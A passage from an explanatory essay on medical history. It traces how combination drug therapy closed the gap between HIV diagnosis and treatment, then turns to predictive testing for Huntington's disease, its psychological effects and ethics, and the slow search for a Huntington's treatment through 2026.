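| Median change in CD4 count at three months | +20 | −9 |

Starting AZT early did not help people live longer. The trial does not show that it was harmful either, because the difference in deaths could easily have arisen by chance, and 22 of the deaths probably had nothing to do with HIV or the drug. The trial does make a large benefit unlikely. A lasting benefit should have been visible even though 418 people in the deferred group took AZT at some point. Before they became ill, people in the immediate group spent 81 percent of their time on the drug, compared with only 16 percent in the deferred group. A smaller US trial, *a controlled trial of early versus late treatment with zidovudine*, also found no fewer deaths with early treatment; there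 were 23 in the early group and 20 in the late group.

The American result was correct but covered too short a period to be a guide. In Concorde, the disease also progressed more slowly during the first year in participants who took AZT immediately, but the advantage then disappeared. Investigators who stop a trial at the first clear sign of benefit may never find out that it is temporary.

The CD4 counts were even more misleading. The immediate group's advantage of about 30 cells lasted at least three years and was far too consistent to be chance, yet it made no difference to survival. Concorde pointed out that a trial judged by CD4 counts might have been stopped early and declared a success. It suggested that AZT might only move poorly functioning cells into the blood, or that the gain was too small to matter, and that a drug with a larger and longer effect might still help patients. When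 the results were first presented in 1993, Pink Sheet reported a similar difference of 35 cells.

### Why one drug failed

*Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* reports that in nearly everyone who took the first HIV drugs, the virus became resistant within six months, and sometimes within weeks. Such rapid resistance was surprising because the infection seemed to be dormant for years. In January 1995, two research groups showed that the virus was active throughout that time.

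*Rapid turnover of plasma virions and CD4 lymphocytes in HIV-1 infection* (David Ho and colleagues, 1995) reported that the amount of virus in patients' blood halved about every two days after they were given a new kind of drug. The drug blocked HIV's protease, an enzyme the virus needs to finish assembling new particles. The body must therefore have been removing virus at that speed before treatment too, and since the level had been steady, infected cells must have been replacing it just as fast.

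Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (1995), in *Viral dynamics in human immunodeficiency virus type 1 infection*, found the same half-life and also tracked the spread of drug resistance. They gave four patients nevirapine, which blocks reverse transcriptase in a different way from AZT. They copied the virus's reverse transcriptase gene from one patient's blood and tested each copy. Before treatment, all 80 copies made an enzyme that nevirapine could block. After 14 days, 45 of 72 were resistant, and after 28 days all 57 were. This patient was already taking AZT and another drug, didanosine. Three drugs were not enough when doctors added the third to two that were no longer suppressing the virus.

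Perelson, Neumann and colleagues (1996), in *HIV-1 Dynamics in Vivo*, then measured how much virus the body makes. They gave five patients the protease inhibitor ritonavir and took 15 blood measurements from each in a week, starting every two hours. Their model has two equations:

dT\*/dt = kVT − δT\*

dV/dt = NδT\* − cV

Here V is the concentration of virus, T the concentration of cells it can infect, and T\* the concentration of infected cells producing virus. In the first equation, the number of infected cells grows as virus infects new cells at a rate k, and shrinks as infected cells die at a rate δ. In the second, each infected cell makes N virus particles during its life, and the body clears particles at a rate c.

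Before treatment the amount of virus is roughly constant, so production must equal clearance, cV. Ritonavir makes new particles unable to infect cells. Virus levels stay flat for about a day, then fall at a pace that depends on c, the clearance rate of free particles, and δ, the loss rate of infected cells. Perelson and colleagues estimated both by fitting the curve. Half the free particles disappeared every six hours, and half the infected cells every 1.6 days. One patient had 52,000 particles per millilitre and a clearance rate of 3.68 per day, so the infection was producing about 191,000 particles per millilitre each day, or 2.9 billion a day across roughly 15 litres of blood plasma and other fluid.

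The five patients produced an average of 10.3 billion virus particles a day, with a range from 0.4 to 32.1 billion. Five patients are too few to estimate the average precisely, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. The calculation assumed that ritonavir worked perfectly, and if it didn't, the true rates were higher. The virus produced a new generation every 2.6 days, or about 140 a year.

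When it copies itself, HIV makes about 3.4 errors per 100,000 bases, the chemical letters of its genes. It has about 10,000 bases, so it makes roughly one error for every three copies. Coffin (1995), in *HIV population dynamics in vivo*, had already argued that HIV was set apart by its huge number of copying cycles, and that every possible single mutation must arise many times a day. A single mutation is enough to make some drugs fail, so some virus resistant to them is present before the first dose, as with streptomycin in tuberculosis.

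Suppose resistance to each of three drugs requires one particular mutation. The chance of an error at a given position in a single copy is 3.4 in 100,000, and an error can produce any of three wrong letters, so the chance of the particular mutation needed is a third of that, or about one in 88,000. The chance of two or three particular mutations in the same copy is the product of their individual chances.

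| Mutations needed in one copy | Chance per copy | With 10 billion copies a day | With 10 million copies a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 88,000 | 110,000 times a day | 110 times a day |
| Two | 1 in 7.8 billion | About once a day | Once in two years |
| Three | 1 in 690 trillion | Once in 190 years | Once in 190,000 years |

The third column counts every virus particle as a separate copy. This overstates the risk, because the error-prone step happens when a virus enters a new cell, and most particles never infect one. The last column is based on 10 million newly infected cells a day. By either count, one drug is hopeless, two are doubtful, and three have a large margin of safety.

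However, the table assumes that all three mutations appear together, and they can also build up one at a time. Viruses with one mutation survive and multiply, even if more slowly, and some of their descendants gain another. *Dynamics of HIV-1 Quasispecies during Antiviral Treatment Dissected Using Ultra-Deep Pyrosequencing* reports that four of five patients had certain resistance mutations before treatment, in up to about one virus in a thousand. Several more important mutations were too rare to detect. In a deliberately pessimistic model in *Optimal Timing and Duration of Induction Therapy for HIV-1 Infection*, one virus in a billion already carries three resistance mutations early in the infection. If ten billion particles are produced a day, ten of them would carry three such mutations.

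Three drugs work better than this suggests because they also stop the build-up. An infection grows only if each infected cell leads, on average, to more than one other. If each of the three drugs can push that number below one alone, a virus that resists one drug still cannot spread, because the other two keep the number below one. With so little virus multiplying, there are also few chances for a second mutation. This works only if the drugs do not share resistance mutations, doctors start them together, and patients keep taking them. For years, doctors had instead added new drugs one by one to a failing treatment, which let the virus develop resistance to one drug at a time.

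### Combination therapy in 1996

Doctors were combining drugs before they had these measurements. In 1995 two large trials, Delta and ACTG 175, showed that AZT with a second drug of the same class worked better than AZT alone. Between December 1995 and March 1996 the FDA approved the first three protease inhibitors, which block a different enzyme than AZT does.

Roy Gulick and colleagues tested the protease inhibitor indinavir in 97 patients who had taken AZT for at least six months. After 24 weeks, the virus had fallen below 500 copies per millilitre, the lowest level the test could measure, in 28 of 31 patients on indinavir, AZT and a third drug, lamivudine. Indinavir alone achieved this in 12 of 28 patients, and AZT with lamivudine in none of 30. Gulick and colleagues published these figures in September 1997, but doctors had heard the early results in 1996 and had begun to change their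 practice.

The trial measured virus levels, and doctors had learned from Concorde not to assume that a better laboratory result meant a longer life. *A Controlled Trial of Two Nucleoside Analogues plus Indinavir* (Hammer, Squires and colleagues, 1997) provided the missing evidence on illness and death. This later trial, ACTG 320, enrolled 1,156 patients with CD4 counts of 200 or less who had already taken AZT, typically for almost two years. All received AZT and lamivudine, and half also received indinavir. After a median of 38 weeks, 33 of the 577 patients on three drugs had developed a new AIDS illness or died, compared with 63 of the 579 on two. Eight patients on three drugs died, compared with 18 on two.

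The monitoring board stopped the trial in February 1997. The evidence on AIDS and death combined is strong, but the evidence on deaths alone is weaker, because there were only 26 and the statistics do not correct for the board's repeated looks at the data. The trial may also have understated the benefit, because more than a quarter of the patients on two drugs stopped their assigned treatment early, and many of those who chose to stop did so to get a protease inhibitor elsewhere or because their virus levels worried them. After 40 weeks, CD4 counts had risen by an average of 121 cells on three drugs and 40 on two. The difference between the groups was almost three times as large as in Concorde, and this time the group with the larger rise did better.

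Mark Harrington of the activist Treatment Action Group called for a new standard of treatment as soon as the results were out, in *It's Time to Change the Standard of Care for People with AIDS* (1997). US deaths from HIV had already begun to fall by then, from about 43,000 in 1995 to 31,000 in 1996, and fell to 16,500 in 1997. Earlier declines in new infections and better prevention of pneumonia probably contributed, but neither could have halved deaths in a single year. Frank Palella and colleagues followed American patients with CD4 counts below 100, who had the most advanced disease. These patients' annual death rate fell from 29 per 100 in 1995 to 9 per 100 by mid-1997, as more of them took protease inhibitors.

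### What closed the gap

HIV offered good drug targets. The virus needs its reverse transcriptase and protease, and both differ enough from human enzymes that a drug can block them with tolerable harm to the patient. Researchers had discovered reverse transcriptase in 1970, thirteen years before they found HIV. By 1989 they had worked out the protease's three-dimensional structure, so chemists could design molecules to fit it. Researchers could also grow HIV in cultured cells almost from the start, which let companies test a compound in days. Hepatitis C had similar enzymes but was much harder to grow, and the gap between diagnosis and treatment lasted twice as long.

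Measuring the virus directly mattered nearly as much. The Concorde trial took more than four years to show that early AZT did not prolong life. Tests for the amount of virus in the blood, which became practical in the early 1990s, could show within days or weeks whether a drug was working or had stopped working. With these tests, researchers could compare drug combinations quickly and see the rapid viral turnover that explained why single drugs failed.

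Money made the work faster. By the mid-1990s the US National Institutes of Health was spending more than a billion dollars a year on AIDS research, and drug companies expected a large market. It is hard to judge how much difference the money made, because there is no similar disease with good targets and little funding to compare. The spending did not produce a vaccine, which US officials in 1984 had hoped to have ready for testing within about two years.

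Activists changed who could get drugs and how quickly. ACT UP, which began in New York in 1987, protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand faster approval. Its protests over the price of AZT, initially around $8,000 to $10,000 a year, helped push the manufacturer to lower it. Activists also won wider access to experimental drugs and seats on the committees that planned trials.

Giving patients early access to drugs sometimes made it harder to learn whether the drugs worked. Concorde's organisers ended the blinded phase of their trial under pressure from participants and doctors, many of whom wanted to try other drugs. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, an activist organisation, opposed early approval of the first protease inhibitor, saquinavir, because it feared that nobody would then find out whether the drug kept people alive. Other activist groups disagreed because they thought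 patients had no time to wait.

The FDA made faster approval a formal policy in 1992. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, but it must then run trials to confirm that benefit. Indinavir was approved this way in March 1996, 42 days after the company applied. If the FDA had waited for the results of the ACTG 320 trial, patients would have waited at least eleven months longer, and thousands would have died in the meantime.

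Accelerated approval worked for indinavir because viral load was a better surrogate than CD4 counts, which had misled doctors about AZT. Viral load measures the cause of the damage rather than one of its effects, and the three-drug combinations changed both measures substantially. A small change in an indirect measure would have been much weaker grounds for approval. But accelerated approval shortened an eleven-year gap by about a year. Researchers spent most of that time finding drugs that attacked the virus in different ways and learning to use them together.

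### After 1996

Perelson and colleagues expected strong drugs to put out the "raging fire" of infection in two to three weeks, but they warned that a few long-lived infected cells could reignite it. In 1997 Perelson and other colleagues estimated that two to three years of perfect treatment might clear these cells. That was far too optimistic, because HIV's genes also persist in resting immune cells, where the virus isn't multiplying and so the drugs have nothing to block. In 1999 Diana Finzi and colleagues found that this reservoir takes about 44 months to halve. At that rate, clearing 100,000 such cells takes about 17 halvings, or more than 60 years.

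Treatment therefore lasts for life. In the SMART trial, published in 2006, people who stopped and restarted treatment according to their CD4 counts were more than twice as likely to die or develop a serious AIDS illness as those who took it continuously. Better drugs also reversed Concorde's finding about early treatment. In the START trial, published in 2015, 4,685 people with HIV and CD4 counts above 500 either started modern drugs at once or waited. There were 42 serious illnesses or deaths in the first group and 96 in the second. Other trials showed that people whose treatment suppresses the virus do not pass it on to sexual partners.

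For most people with HIV, though, the gap lasted beyond 1996, because they lived in Africa and could not afford drugs that cost more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year, and international funding followed from 2002. At the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were on treatment, out of some four million who needed it. South Africa's government made the delay worse by questioning whether HIV caused AIDS and holding back drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that its policies had led to more than 330,000 deaths. Worldwide, AIDS deaths peaked in about 2004, eight years after effective treatment arrived.

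According to UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people with HIV were on treatment by the end of 2024, but 630,000 still died that year. In early 2025 the United States abruptly froze foreign aid, including much of the money for HIV programmes. UNAIDS warned that a permanent end to American funding, with nothing to replace it, could cause four million additional deaths by 2029.

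Prevention has improved a great deal even without a vaccine. One injection of the drug lenacapavir protects people for six months. In a trial among young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who received it caught HIV, compared with 16 of the 1,068 who were given a standard daily prevention pill. The FDA approved it for prevention in June 2025. Its US list price is about $28,000 a year, but manufacturers have agreed to sell generic versions in poorer countries for about $40 a year from 2027, so the delay in reaching Africa should be much shorter than it was for treatment.

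A handful of people have been cured of HIV. The first, Timothy Ray Brown, received a bone marrow transplant in Berlin in 2007 from a donor whose cells lacked a protein that HIV usually needs to enter them. By 2025 doctors had reported about ten similar cases. All the patients needed a transplant for cancer, and the procedure is too dangerous for anyone who can control HIV with pills. Researchers are also trying to reactivate the hidden virus so that the immune system can find it, or to control it with antibodies. In RIO, a British and Danish trial that reported early results in 2025, people stopped their pills after receiving two long-acting antibodies or a placebo. Twenty weeks later, the virus was still under control in about three quarters of those given the antibodies and about one in ten of those given the placebo. The antibodies were probably still present in many of the people who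 received them, so the trial has not yet shown how many people can control the virus on their own.

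## Predictive testing for Huntington's disease without a treatment, from 1983

Clinics began predictive testing for Huntington's disease in 1986. Nearly four decades later, *Genetic testing for Huntington's disease* (Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues, 2025) reported that no known treatment changes the course of the disease. By contrast, someone who tested positive for HIV in 1986 and lived another ten years could then take drugs that controlled the infection. Most people at risk of Huntington's have never taken the test. Those who did mostly coped better than doctors had feared, but they had wanted to know and had usually had counselling first.

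Huntington's disease slowly destroys brain cells, which causes involuntary movements, mental decline and changes in mood and behaviour. *Huntington's Disease Genetics* (Myers, 2004) gives an average age of onset of 40 and an average survival of 17 to 20 years after that. The gene variant that causes the disease is dominant, so one copy from either parent is enough. Each child of a carrier has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it, and many carriers have children before they feel ill.

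### The family test and the direct test

In 1983, James Gusella, Nancy Wexler and colleagues found a DNA marker that lies close to the Huntington's gene and comes in several versions. The version that accompanies the disease in one family may accompany the healthy gene in another. A laboratory therefore had to test several relatives, at least one of them ill, to learn which version accompanied the disease in that family, and then check whether the person at risk had inherited it. Clinics first offered this linkage test in 1986, so the gap between diagnosis and treatment starts then.

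Even in a suitable family, the linkage test had a 2 to 4 percent chance of being wrong, because chromosomes exchange pieces when the body makes eggs and sperm, and an exchange can separate the marker from the gene. *The Tiresias complex* (Wexler, 1992) reports that people with a low-risk result treated it as certain. At Johns Hopkins University, people who had learned that their risk was at least 96 percent later put it back at about 50 percent.

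The linkage test also let couples test a pregnancy without testing the parent at risk. Through that parent, a fetus inherits the relevant part of chromosome 4 from one of two grandparents. If it came from the healthy grandparent, the fetus had a 1 or 2 percent risk, and if it came from the grandparent with Huntington's, the fetus had the same 50 percent risk as the parent. With the higher risk, the couple had to decide whether to end a pregnancy that had an even chance of being unaffected. If they continued it and the parent later fell ill, they would know that the child would too.

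In 1993 researchers found the gene for Huntington's. The DNA letters CAG repeat near its start, normally about 20 times but more in people with the disease. A laboratory could now count the repeats in one person's blood, without involving relatives.

| CAG repeats | What the count means for the person | What it means for their children |
|---|---|---|
| 26 or fewer | Will not develop the disease | No known added risk |
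| 27 to 35 | Will not develop the disease | The repeat may lengthen into the disease range, mainly when the father passes it on |
| 36 to 39 | May or may not develop the disease | A child who inherits the repeat may have a longer one |
| 40 or more | Will develop the disease, if they live long enough | Each child has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the disease |

About half of people with 39 repeats and about 30 percent of those with 38 develop symptoms by age 70. Hensman Moss and colleagues think these figures are too high for people with the usual form of the repeat. Myers cautions more generally that people with these repeat counts who stay healthy may never come to a clinic's attention.

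A count of 40 or more repeats does not show when the disease will start. More repeats mean earlier symptoms on average, but among people with 44 repeats, symptoms began at ages ranging from 31 to 66. Laboratories also miscount. When a European research project remeasured 1,326 samples, its count differed from the local laboratory's in about 51 percent of them, often by very little. However, the new counts moved 36 people from "may develop the disease" to "will", and 11 the other way.

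### How many people took the test

In surveys before the test existed, between half and four fifths of people at risk typically said they would take it, but far fewer did. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, counted 9,407 predictive tests at the 23 British centres between 1993 and 2014. They estimated that 17.4 percent of adults at 50 percent risk had taken one.

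The count of tests is nearly complete, but the number of people at risk had to be estimated because nobody has a list of them. Baig and colleagues assumed that 12.3 adults in every 100,000 had the disease and that there were 4.2 people at 50 percent risk for each patient. They then added the people who came to be at risk over the next 21 years, as doctors diagnosed new patients. The total was roughly 48,000 people, of whom about 8,400 took the test.

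Other methods produce very different estimates. The same British group had estimated uptake at 18 percent after only four years of testing, but that figure was high because the group assumed fewer patients and ignored people newly at risk. A Slovenian study reported 44.7 percent, but it counted only people at risk whom clinics already knew about. Studies in Northern Ireland and the Australian state of Victoria used a method like Baig's and found 12 to 15 percent.

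Some of the other 83 percent of British people at risk will take the test later, and others do not know they are at risk, so not all of them have refused it. Myers cites an estimate that 24 percent of new patients have no family history of the disease. But demand did not grow over time. British centres performed about 535 tests a year on people at 50 percent risk between 1994 and 1998, and about 362 a year after that.

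In Britain, 45 percent of results were positive among people who had started with a 50 percent risk. Carriers who fall ill young never take a predictive test, so people from this group who are still healthy in their late thirties have a slightly lower than 50 percent chance of carrying the gene. The figures would fit if 18 percent of carriers had already developed symptoms. Out of 100 carriers and 100 non-carriers, 82 carriers and all 100 non-carriers would then be left to test, and 82 out of 182 is 45 percent.

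### Why people declined

The Prospective Huntington At-Risk Observational Study (PHAROS) ran from 1999 to 2008 and recruited 1,001 people who had chosen not to learn whether they carried the gene. Participants let researchers analyse their DNA on the understanding that nobody would tell them the result. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington’s Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019) describes the reasons 733 of them gave.

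HealthDay (2019) reported that 66 percent cited the lack of an effective cure or treatment as a reason, and 66 percent said they could not undo the knowledge once they had it, so at least three in ten must have given both reasons. Few complained about the length or burden of the testing process.

If the lack of a treatment puts so many people off testing, a good treatment should increase demand, much as advice about HIV testing changed in 1989 once doctors could prevent pneumonia. Some people would probably still decline. *1993–2014*, a study of two decades of testing at a clinic in Genoa, found that applicants' main reason against testing was that they would find a positive result hard to accept. People also worry about insurance. *Huntington's disease*, a 2024 primer for physicians, explains that insurers in Britain may ask for the result of a predictive Huntington's test when a customer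 wants more than £500,000 of cover.

### Effects on people who took the test

Before testing began, many doctors feared that bad results would lead to suicides. *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) followed 135 participants in the Canadian testing programme for a year. Thirty-seven learned that their risk had gone up, 58 learned that it had gone down, and 40 had no change in risk. All had counselling before and after, and filled in standard questionnaires on distress, depression and well-being.

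The people who got good news were less distressed at every follow-up than before the test. Those who got bad news were no worse off than before, and their distress and depression fell slightly over the year. After twelve months, both groups were less depressed and had a greater sense of well-being than the people whose risk had not changed.

Uncertainty therefore seems to be harmful in itself, and even bad news may relieve it. But everyone in the study had sought testing, so those who got no answer may have been disappointed in a way that people who never wanted one would not be. The group that received bad news was also too small to reveal rare crises. If 2 percent of people who received a bad result had a serious crisis, a group of 37 would include fewer than one on average.

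Almqvist, Bloch and colleagues (1999), in *A worldwide assessment of the frequency of suicide, suicide attempts*, sent questionnaires to testing centres around the world. Among 4,527 people who had taken the test, 5 had killed themselves, 21 had attempted suicide and 18 had been hospitalised for psychiatric reasons, a total of 44 people, or just under 1 percent. A recent psychiatric history and unemployment both raised the risk. According to Alzforum's *The Specter of Suicide*, the rate was 2 percent among people who learned they carried the gene and 0.3 percent among those who learned they did not.

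The test result alone cannot explain this difference, because some carriers were already becoming ill. All five people who killed themselves had signs of the disease, as did 19 of the other 39. Huntington's itself greatly increases the risk of suicide. Alothman, Marshall and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of mortality from suicide in patients with Huntington’s disease*, found that patients in England had about nine times other people's odds of dying by suicide. *Critical periods of suicide risk in Huntington's disease* (2005) reports suicidal thoughts in 9.1 percent of people at risk whose neurological examination was normal, and in about twice that share of those with slight signs of the disease.

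Even so, the test result probably affected the risk of a crisis. Of the 13 people without symptoms who had a crisis within a year of the test, 11 had received bad news, compared with about six expected by chance. The centres had also lost touch with 119 people, nearly three times the number known to have had a crisis. Counting all of them as crises would raise the overall rate to 3.6 percent, but the true rate is probably much closer to 1 percent. That risk is low enough to justify offering the test, though it still calls for careful follow-up.

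### Wexler's case for caution

Nancy Wexler helped find the marker, led the search for the gene and directed the testing programme at Columbia University in New York. She was also at risk, because her mother had died of Huntington's, but she chose not to take the test. Green (2004), in *Presymptomatic Genetic Testing for Neurodegenerative Diseases*, quotes her asking, "What's on the plus side?" In 2020 she disclosed that she had the disease.

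*The Tiresias complex* is named after the blind prophet who laments in Sophocles's play about Oedipus that it is "but sorrow to be wise when wisdom profits not". Wexler had interviewed more than 100 people at risk and their relatives, and she doubted that most of them had thought through what a bad result would do to them. They had detailed plans for good news but only vague ones for bad news. Many told her that they needed the result to decide whether to marry, change jobs or stay in school, but when she pressed them, the decision usually did not depend on it.

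Wexler also saw a contradiction in wanting the test to escape anxiety, and asked why someone who could not bear a 50 percent chance of the disease would find near certainty easier. She drew on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had found that people take bigger gambles when they believe they are already losing. By that reasoning, someone who sees living at risk as unbearable will gamble on the test, but counselling might change that view without any test. She often suggested that parents who wanted to be tested only for their children's sake store a DNA sample and wait a few years to see what research produced, and many were relieved.

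The Canadian results came out four months after Wexler's paper, and they are evidence against her doubt that people would adjust to bad news. Every participant had received the counselling she wanted, so the results give no reason to drop it, but they also don't show how much it helped.

Wexler had been describing these dangers since 1985, and her work helped shape how clinics offer the test. An international committee of patients' organisations and neurologists wrote the first guidelines, then revised them after the gene was discovered and again in 2013, according to *Genetic testing for monogenic forms of motor neuron disease/amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*. Under the usual protocol, a counsellor first explains the disease, the test and what each result would mean, and encourages the person to bring a companion. The clinic takes blood only at a second visit, because people who have given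 a sample feel committed to going through with the test. About a third of the people who came to Myers's programme never returned for that second visit. Clinics also offer support after the result, and they almost never test children.

No authority enforced the protocol, and in 1992 Wexler complained of serious errors by clinics that had ignored it. Counselling still varies in quality. Hensman Moss and colleagues include an account by a woman who took the test after graduating from university in 2018. She had two counselling sessions beforehand, but nobody offered her more after the positive result. The clinic also gave her outdated information about when symptoms would begin, as she learned three months later at a local conference. She was still glad she had taken the test.

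### The right not to know

The main argument for a right not to know is that a positive result can do lasting harm and leads to no treatment, so only the person who will live with the result should decide whether to be tested. Wexler thought this right needed defending because people tend to assume knowledge is always good. When the test was imprecise, people could cite its error rate as a respectable excuse for declining it. She expected that an accurate test would leave them with only their own preference as a reason, and that they might feel obliged to take it.

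One objection is that a couple may want to spare their own child the disease. Each child of an untested person at 50 percent risk has a 25 percent chance of inheriting the gene. This objection does not depend on eliminating the disease, which would keep appearing through new mutations even if every carrier chose not to have children. Myers describes people who came for testing because they believed that such a choice would end the disease in one generation. Testing only the pregnancy can protect the child, often without revealing whether the at-risk parent is a carrier, but a positive result from a direct test of the fetus shows that the parent is one too.

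Doctors can also learn something that their patient does not want to know. *The Right to Ignore Genetic Risk in the Genomic Era* (Erez, Plunkett and colleagues, 2010) discusses a man at risk who wanted to know about his unborn child but not about himself. The clinic found that he did not carry the gene. If it kept this from him, the couple might have later pregnancies tested unnecessarily. Telling him would relieve him, but it would break the agreement not to tell him his result. If a clinic always passed on good news, patients could also infer bad news from its silence.

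The same difficulty arises when a carrier begins to show signs of the disease, which doctors can sometimes detect up to ten years before the usual diagnosis. McCusker and Loy (2017), in *Huntington Disease*, point out that telling patients early respects their right to know and allows the doctor to be honest, while waiting lets patients live normally for longer and avoids discrimination. Because there is no treatment to start, a delay does the patient little medical harm, so the right not to know is strongest here. That right would be considerably weaker if early treatment could save brain cells.

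### What people did with a result

Among people in Britain whose reasons for testing Baig and colleagues recorded, 70.5 percent wanted to reduce uncertainty, 57.7 percent wanted to plan for the future, and 38.3 percent wanted to inform relatives. 23 percent were making decisions about having children, and 9.6 percent hoped for future treatments. People could give more than one reason.

After a positive result, couples could avoid passing on the gene by testing a pregnancy, using donated eggs or sperm, adopting, having no children, or using IVF and testing the embryos before choosing one. Hensman Moss and colleagues quote a 39-year-old man who waited to take the test until he and his partner wanted a family. He had 40 repeats, and the couple began IVF with embryo testing.

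Wexler heard from testing centres that people with good results felt freer to change other parts of their lives, while those with bad results tended not to make the changes they had talked about. Her evidence was anecdotal and covered only the first few years. The woman who took the test after university did make changes, bringing forward her travels and other goals.

Carriers could also help research. The PREDICT-HD study followed 1,155 people who knew they had the gene, and 317 people without it, at 32 sites in six countries. *Mild Cognitive Impairment as an Early Landmark in Huntington's Disease* describes their yearly assessments between 2002 and 2014. Long studies like this showed that the disease begins to affect people years before doctors would normally diagnose it. Researchers need to know this to treat people early and measure whether the treatment works.

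Enroll-HD, an international registry that began in 2012, is much larger. Its participants include patients, carriers without symptoms, people at risk and relatives without the gene, and they return each year for tests of movement, thinking and mood. Van Duijn, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence of completed suicide and suicide attempts in a global prospective study*, used records from 20,912 participants to estimate the rates of suicide and suicide attempts, so that researchers testing a new drug can tell whether it raises them.

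People can join Enroll-HD without learning their own result, but trials of drugs meant to delay the disease usually need participants who know they carry the gene. Karen Anderson, who led the analysis of PHAROS, worries that such trials may push people into a test they have avoided for years and that may still not be in their interest.

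## The search for a Huntington's treatment, 1993 to 2026

Researchers found the Huntington's gene in 1993, but by late 2026 no regulator had approved a drug that slows the disease. The candidate closest to approval is AMT-130, a gene therapy that surgeons inject into the brain. The FDA plans to decide on it by 1 May 2027. The main evidence comes from 12 patients, whom the developer compared with people in a registry instead of a randomised control group. The FDA has changed its position more than once on whether that is enough.

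### Why the gene did not lead to a drug

The gene carries the instructions for a protein called huntingtin. Each CAG adds one glutamine, an amino acid, so a long repeat produces a protein with too many glutamines in a row. This protein builds up in neurons and damages them. Diet can control PKU because the harm comes from a nutrient in food, but in Huntington's disease patients' own cells make the harmful protein throughout life, so a treatment has to interfere with the cells themselves.

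HIV drugs could attack viral enzymes that differ from human ones, but the harmful protein in Huntington's is nearly identical to a normal one. Most people with the disease make both normal huntingtin, from the healthy copy of the gene, and an expanded form, from the other copy. A drug that lowers one usually lowers both. *A new hope for patients with Huntington's disease?* (2025), a journal editorial, notes that huntingtin helps neurons develop, survive and move materials along their fibres, although its exact role is unclear. Mice that lack the protein die before birth, and nobody knows how much of it an adult brain can safely lose.

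Some researchers are trying to lower only the expanded protein. *CAG-targeting artificial miRNA with reduced off-target risk* describes a treatment aimed at the repeat itself. In mice, it cut the expanded protein by about 70 percent at the higher dose and left the normal protein unchanged. But these mice carried 125 repeats, about three times as many as most patients inherit, which probably made it easier to lower only the expanded protein. In 2024 the company Wave Life Sciences reported a smaller selective effect in patients. Its drug targets a one-letter difference elsewhere in the gene that only some patients have.

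A drug also has to reach the striatum, the region deep in the brain where the disease does most damage. The lining of the brain's blood vessels keeps out most large molecules. Doctors can inject a drug into the fluid around the spine, but more of it reaches the surface of the brain than the striatum. *Huntington's disease clinical trials update* (2026) describes SRP-1005, which patients would instead receive as an injection under the skin. It attaches to a receptor that normally carries iron into the brain. In February 2026, New Zealand's regulator allowed the first human trial.

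Huntington's progresses slowly, so trials take years. In one set of untreated patients, ability to manage everyday life fell by an average of 0.88 points on a 13-point scale in three years. A drug that halved the decline would spare the average patient less than half a point over those three years. By contrast, the first AZT trial showed a large difference in deaths within six months. Two early trials tested whether food supplements could slow Huntington's, one giving creatine to 553 people and the other testing coenzyme Q10 in 609. Investigators stopped both in 2014, after five years or more, because they had almost no chance of showing a benefit.

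HIV researchers could also measure the virus in blood and see within weeks whether a drug was working. The nearest equivalent for Huntington's is neurofilament light, a protein that leaks from damaged neurons into the spinal fluid, but nobody has proved that a drug that lowers it will keep patients well.

Finally, much of the damage comes before the symptoms. In 2020 Rachael Scahill, Sarah Tabrizi and colleagues compared 64 young carriers, on average about 24 years from their expected onset, with 67 people without the mutation. The carriers thought and functioned normally, but their spinal fluid already contained more neurofilament light. Treatment that starts after symptoms appear may therefore be too late to do much good, as the PKU diet was for older children. Trials in healthy carriers would take even longer.

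### The repeat grows during life

In some brain cells, the repeat keeps growing beyond its inherited length. In 2003, Laura Kennedy and colleagues found striatal cells with as many as 1,000 repeats in people who had inherited far fewer.

The growth comes from faulty DNA repair. When the two strands of DNA separate and close again, some of the extra repeats can bulge out in a loop. Repair proteins, including MSH3, detect the loop, but the repair can copy the extra letters into the other strand and lengthen the gene. Neurons live for decades without being replaced, so small additions accumulate.

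For years it was unclear whether this growth mattered. In 2019, a genetic study of more than 9,000 patients provided strong evidence that it did. The study looked for other genes that make the disease start earlier or later than the inherited repeat would predict, and several of those it found were DNA repair genes, including MSH3. It also found an effect from a change within the repeat itself. CAG and CAA both add glutamine to the protein, and most people have a CAA near the end of the repeat. In a few people it has changed to CAG, which lengthens the unbroken run of CAGs without adding any glutamine. These people fell ill earlier, although the change should have made no difference if the protein alone set the pace of the disease.

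In 2025 Robert Handsaker, Steven McCarroll and colleagues reported measurements of single cells from donated brains. In the striatal neurons that the disease destroys, inherited stretches of 40 to 45 repeats had grown to between 100 and more than 500. Neurons with up to about 150 repeats showed no obvious ill effects. Beyond that, they stopped behaving like normal neurons and then died. The group estimated that a stretch takes decades to reach about 80 repeats and then only a few years to reach 150. At any one time, most of a carrier's neurons would therefore contain a gene that is still harmless but getting longer.

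This finding suggested a new target for treatment. A drug that blocked MSH3 might keep the CAG repeat in neurons below the harmful length, and carriers could take it before they lost any neurons. Removing MSH3 has prevented much of the damage in mice. *Huntington's disease clinical trials update* reports that the company LoQus23 chose a pill of this kind, LQT-23, as its lead candidate in January 2026 but had not yet tested it in people. The main worry is safety, because people born without working MSH3 tend to develop bowel growths that can become cancerous, and healthy carriers might have to take the drug for decades.

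The same finding makes it less certain that lowering huntingtin will work. If the protein mainly harms neurons whose repeats have passed 150, a drug that lowers it can help only a small share of neurons at any moment. It could still keep those neurons alive, and more neurons cross the threshold all the time. Researchers inferred the threshold for one type of neuron from brains examined after death, so they could not watch any single cell pass through the stages.

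### Drugs for symptoms

In 2008 the FDA approved tetrabenazine for the involuntary movements of Huntington's disease. It was the first drug approved for the disease in the United States, but chemists had made it in the 1950s, and its development did not depend on the discovery of the gene. It reduces the amount of dopamine, a chemical messenger, that neurons can release. In a 12-week trial with 84 patients, movement scores improved by 5 points on a 28-point scale with the drug and by 1.5 points with placebo.

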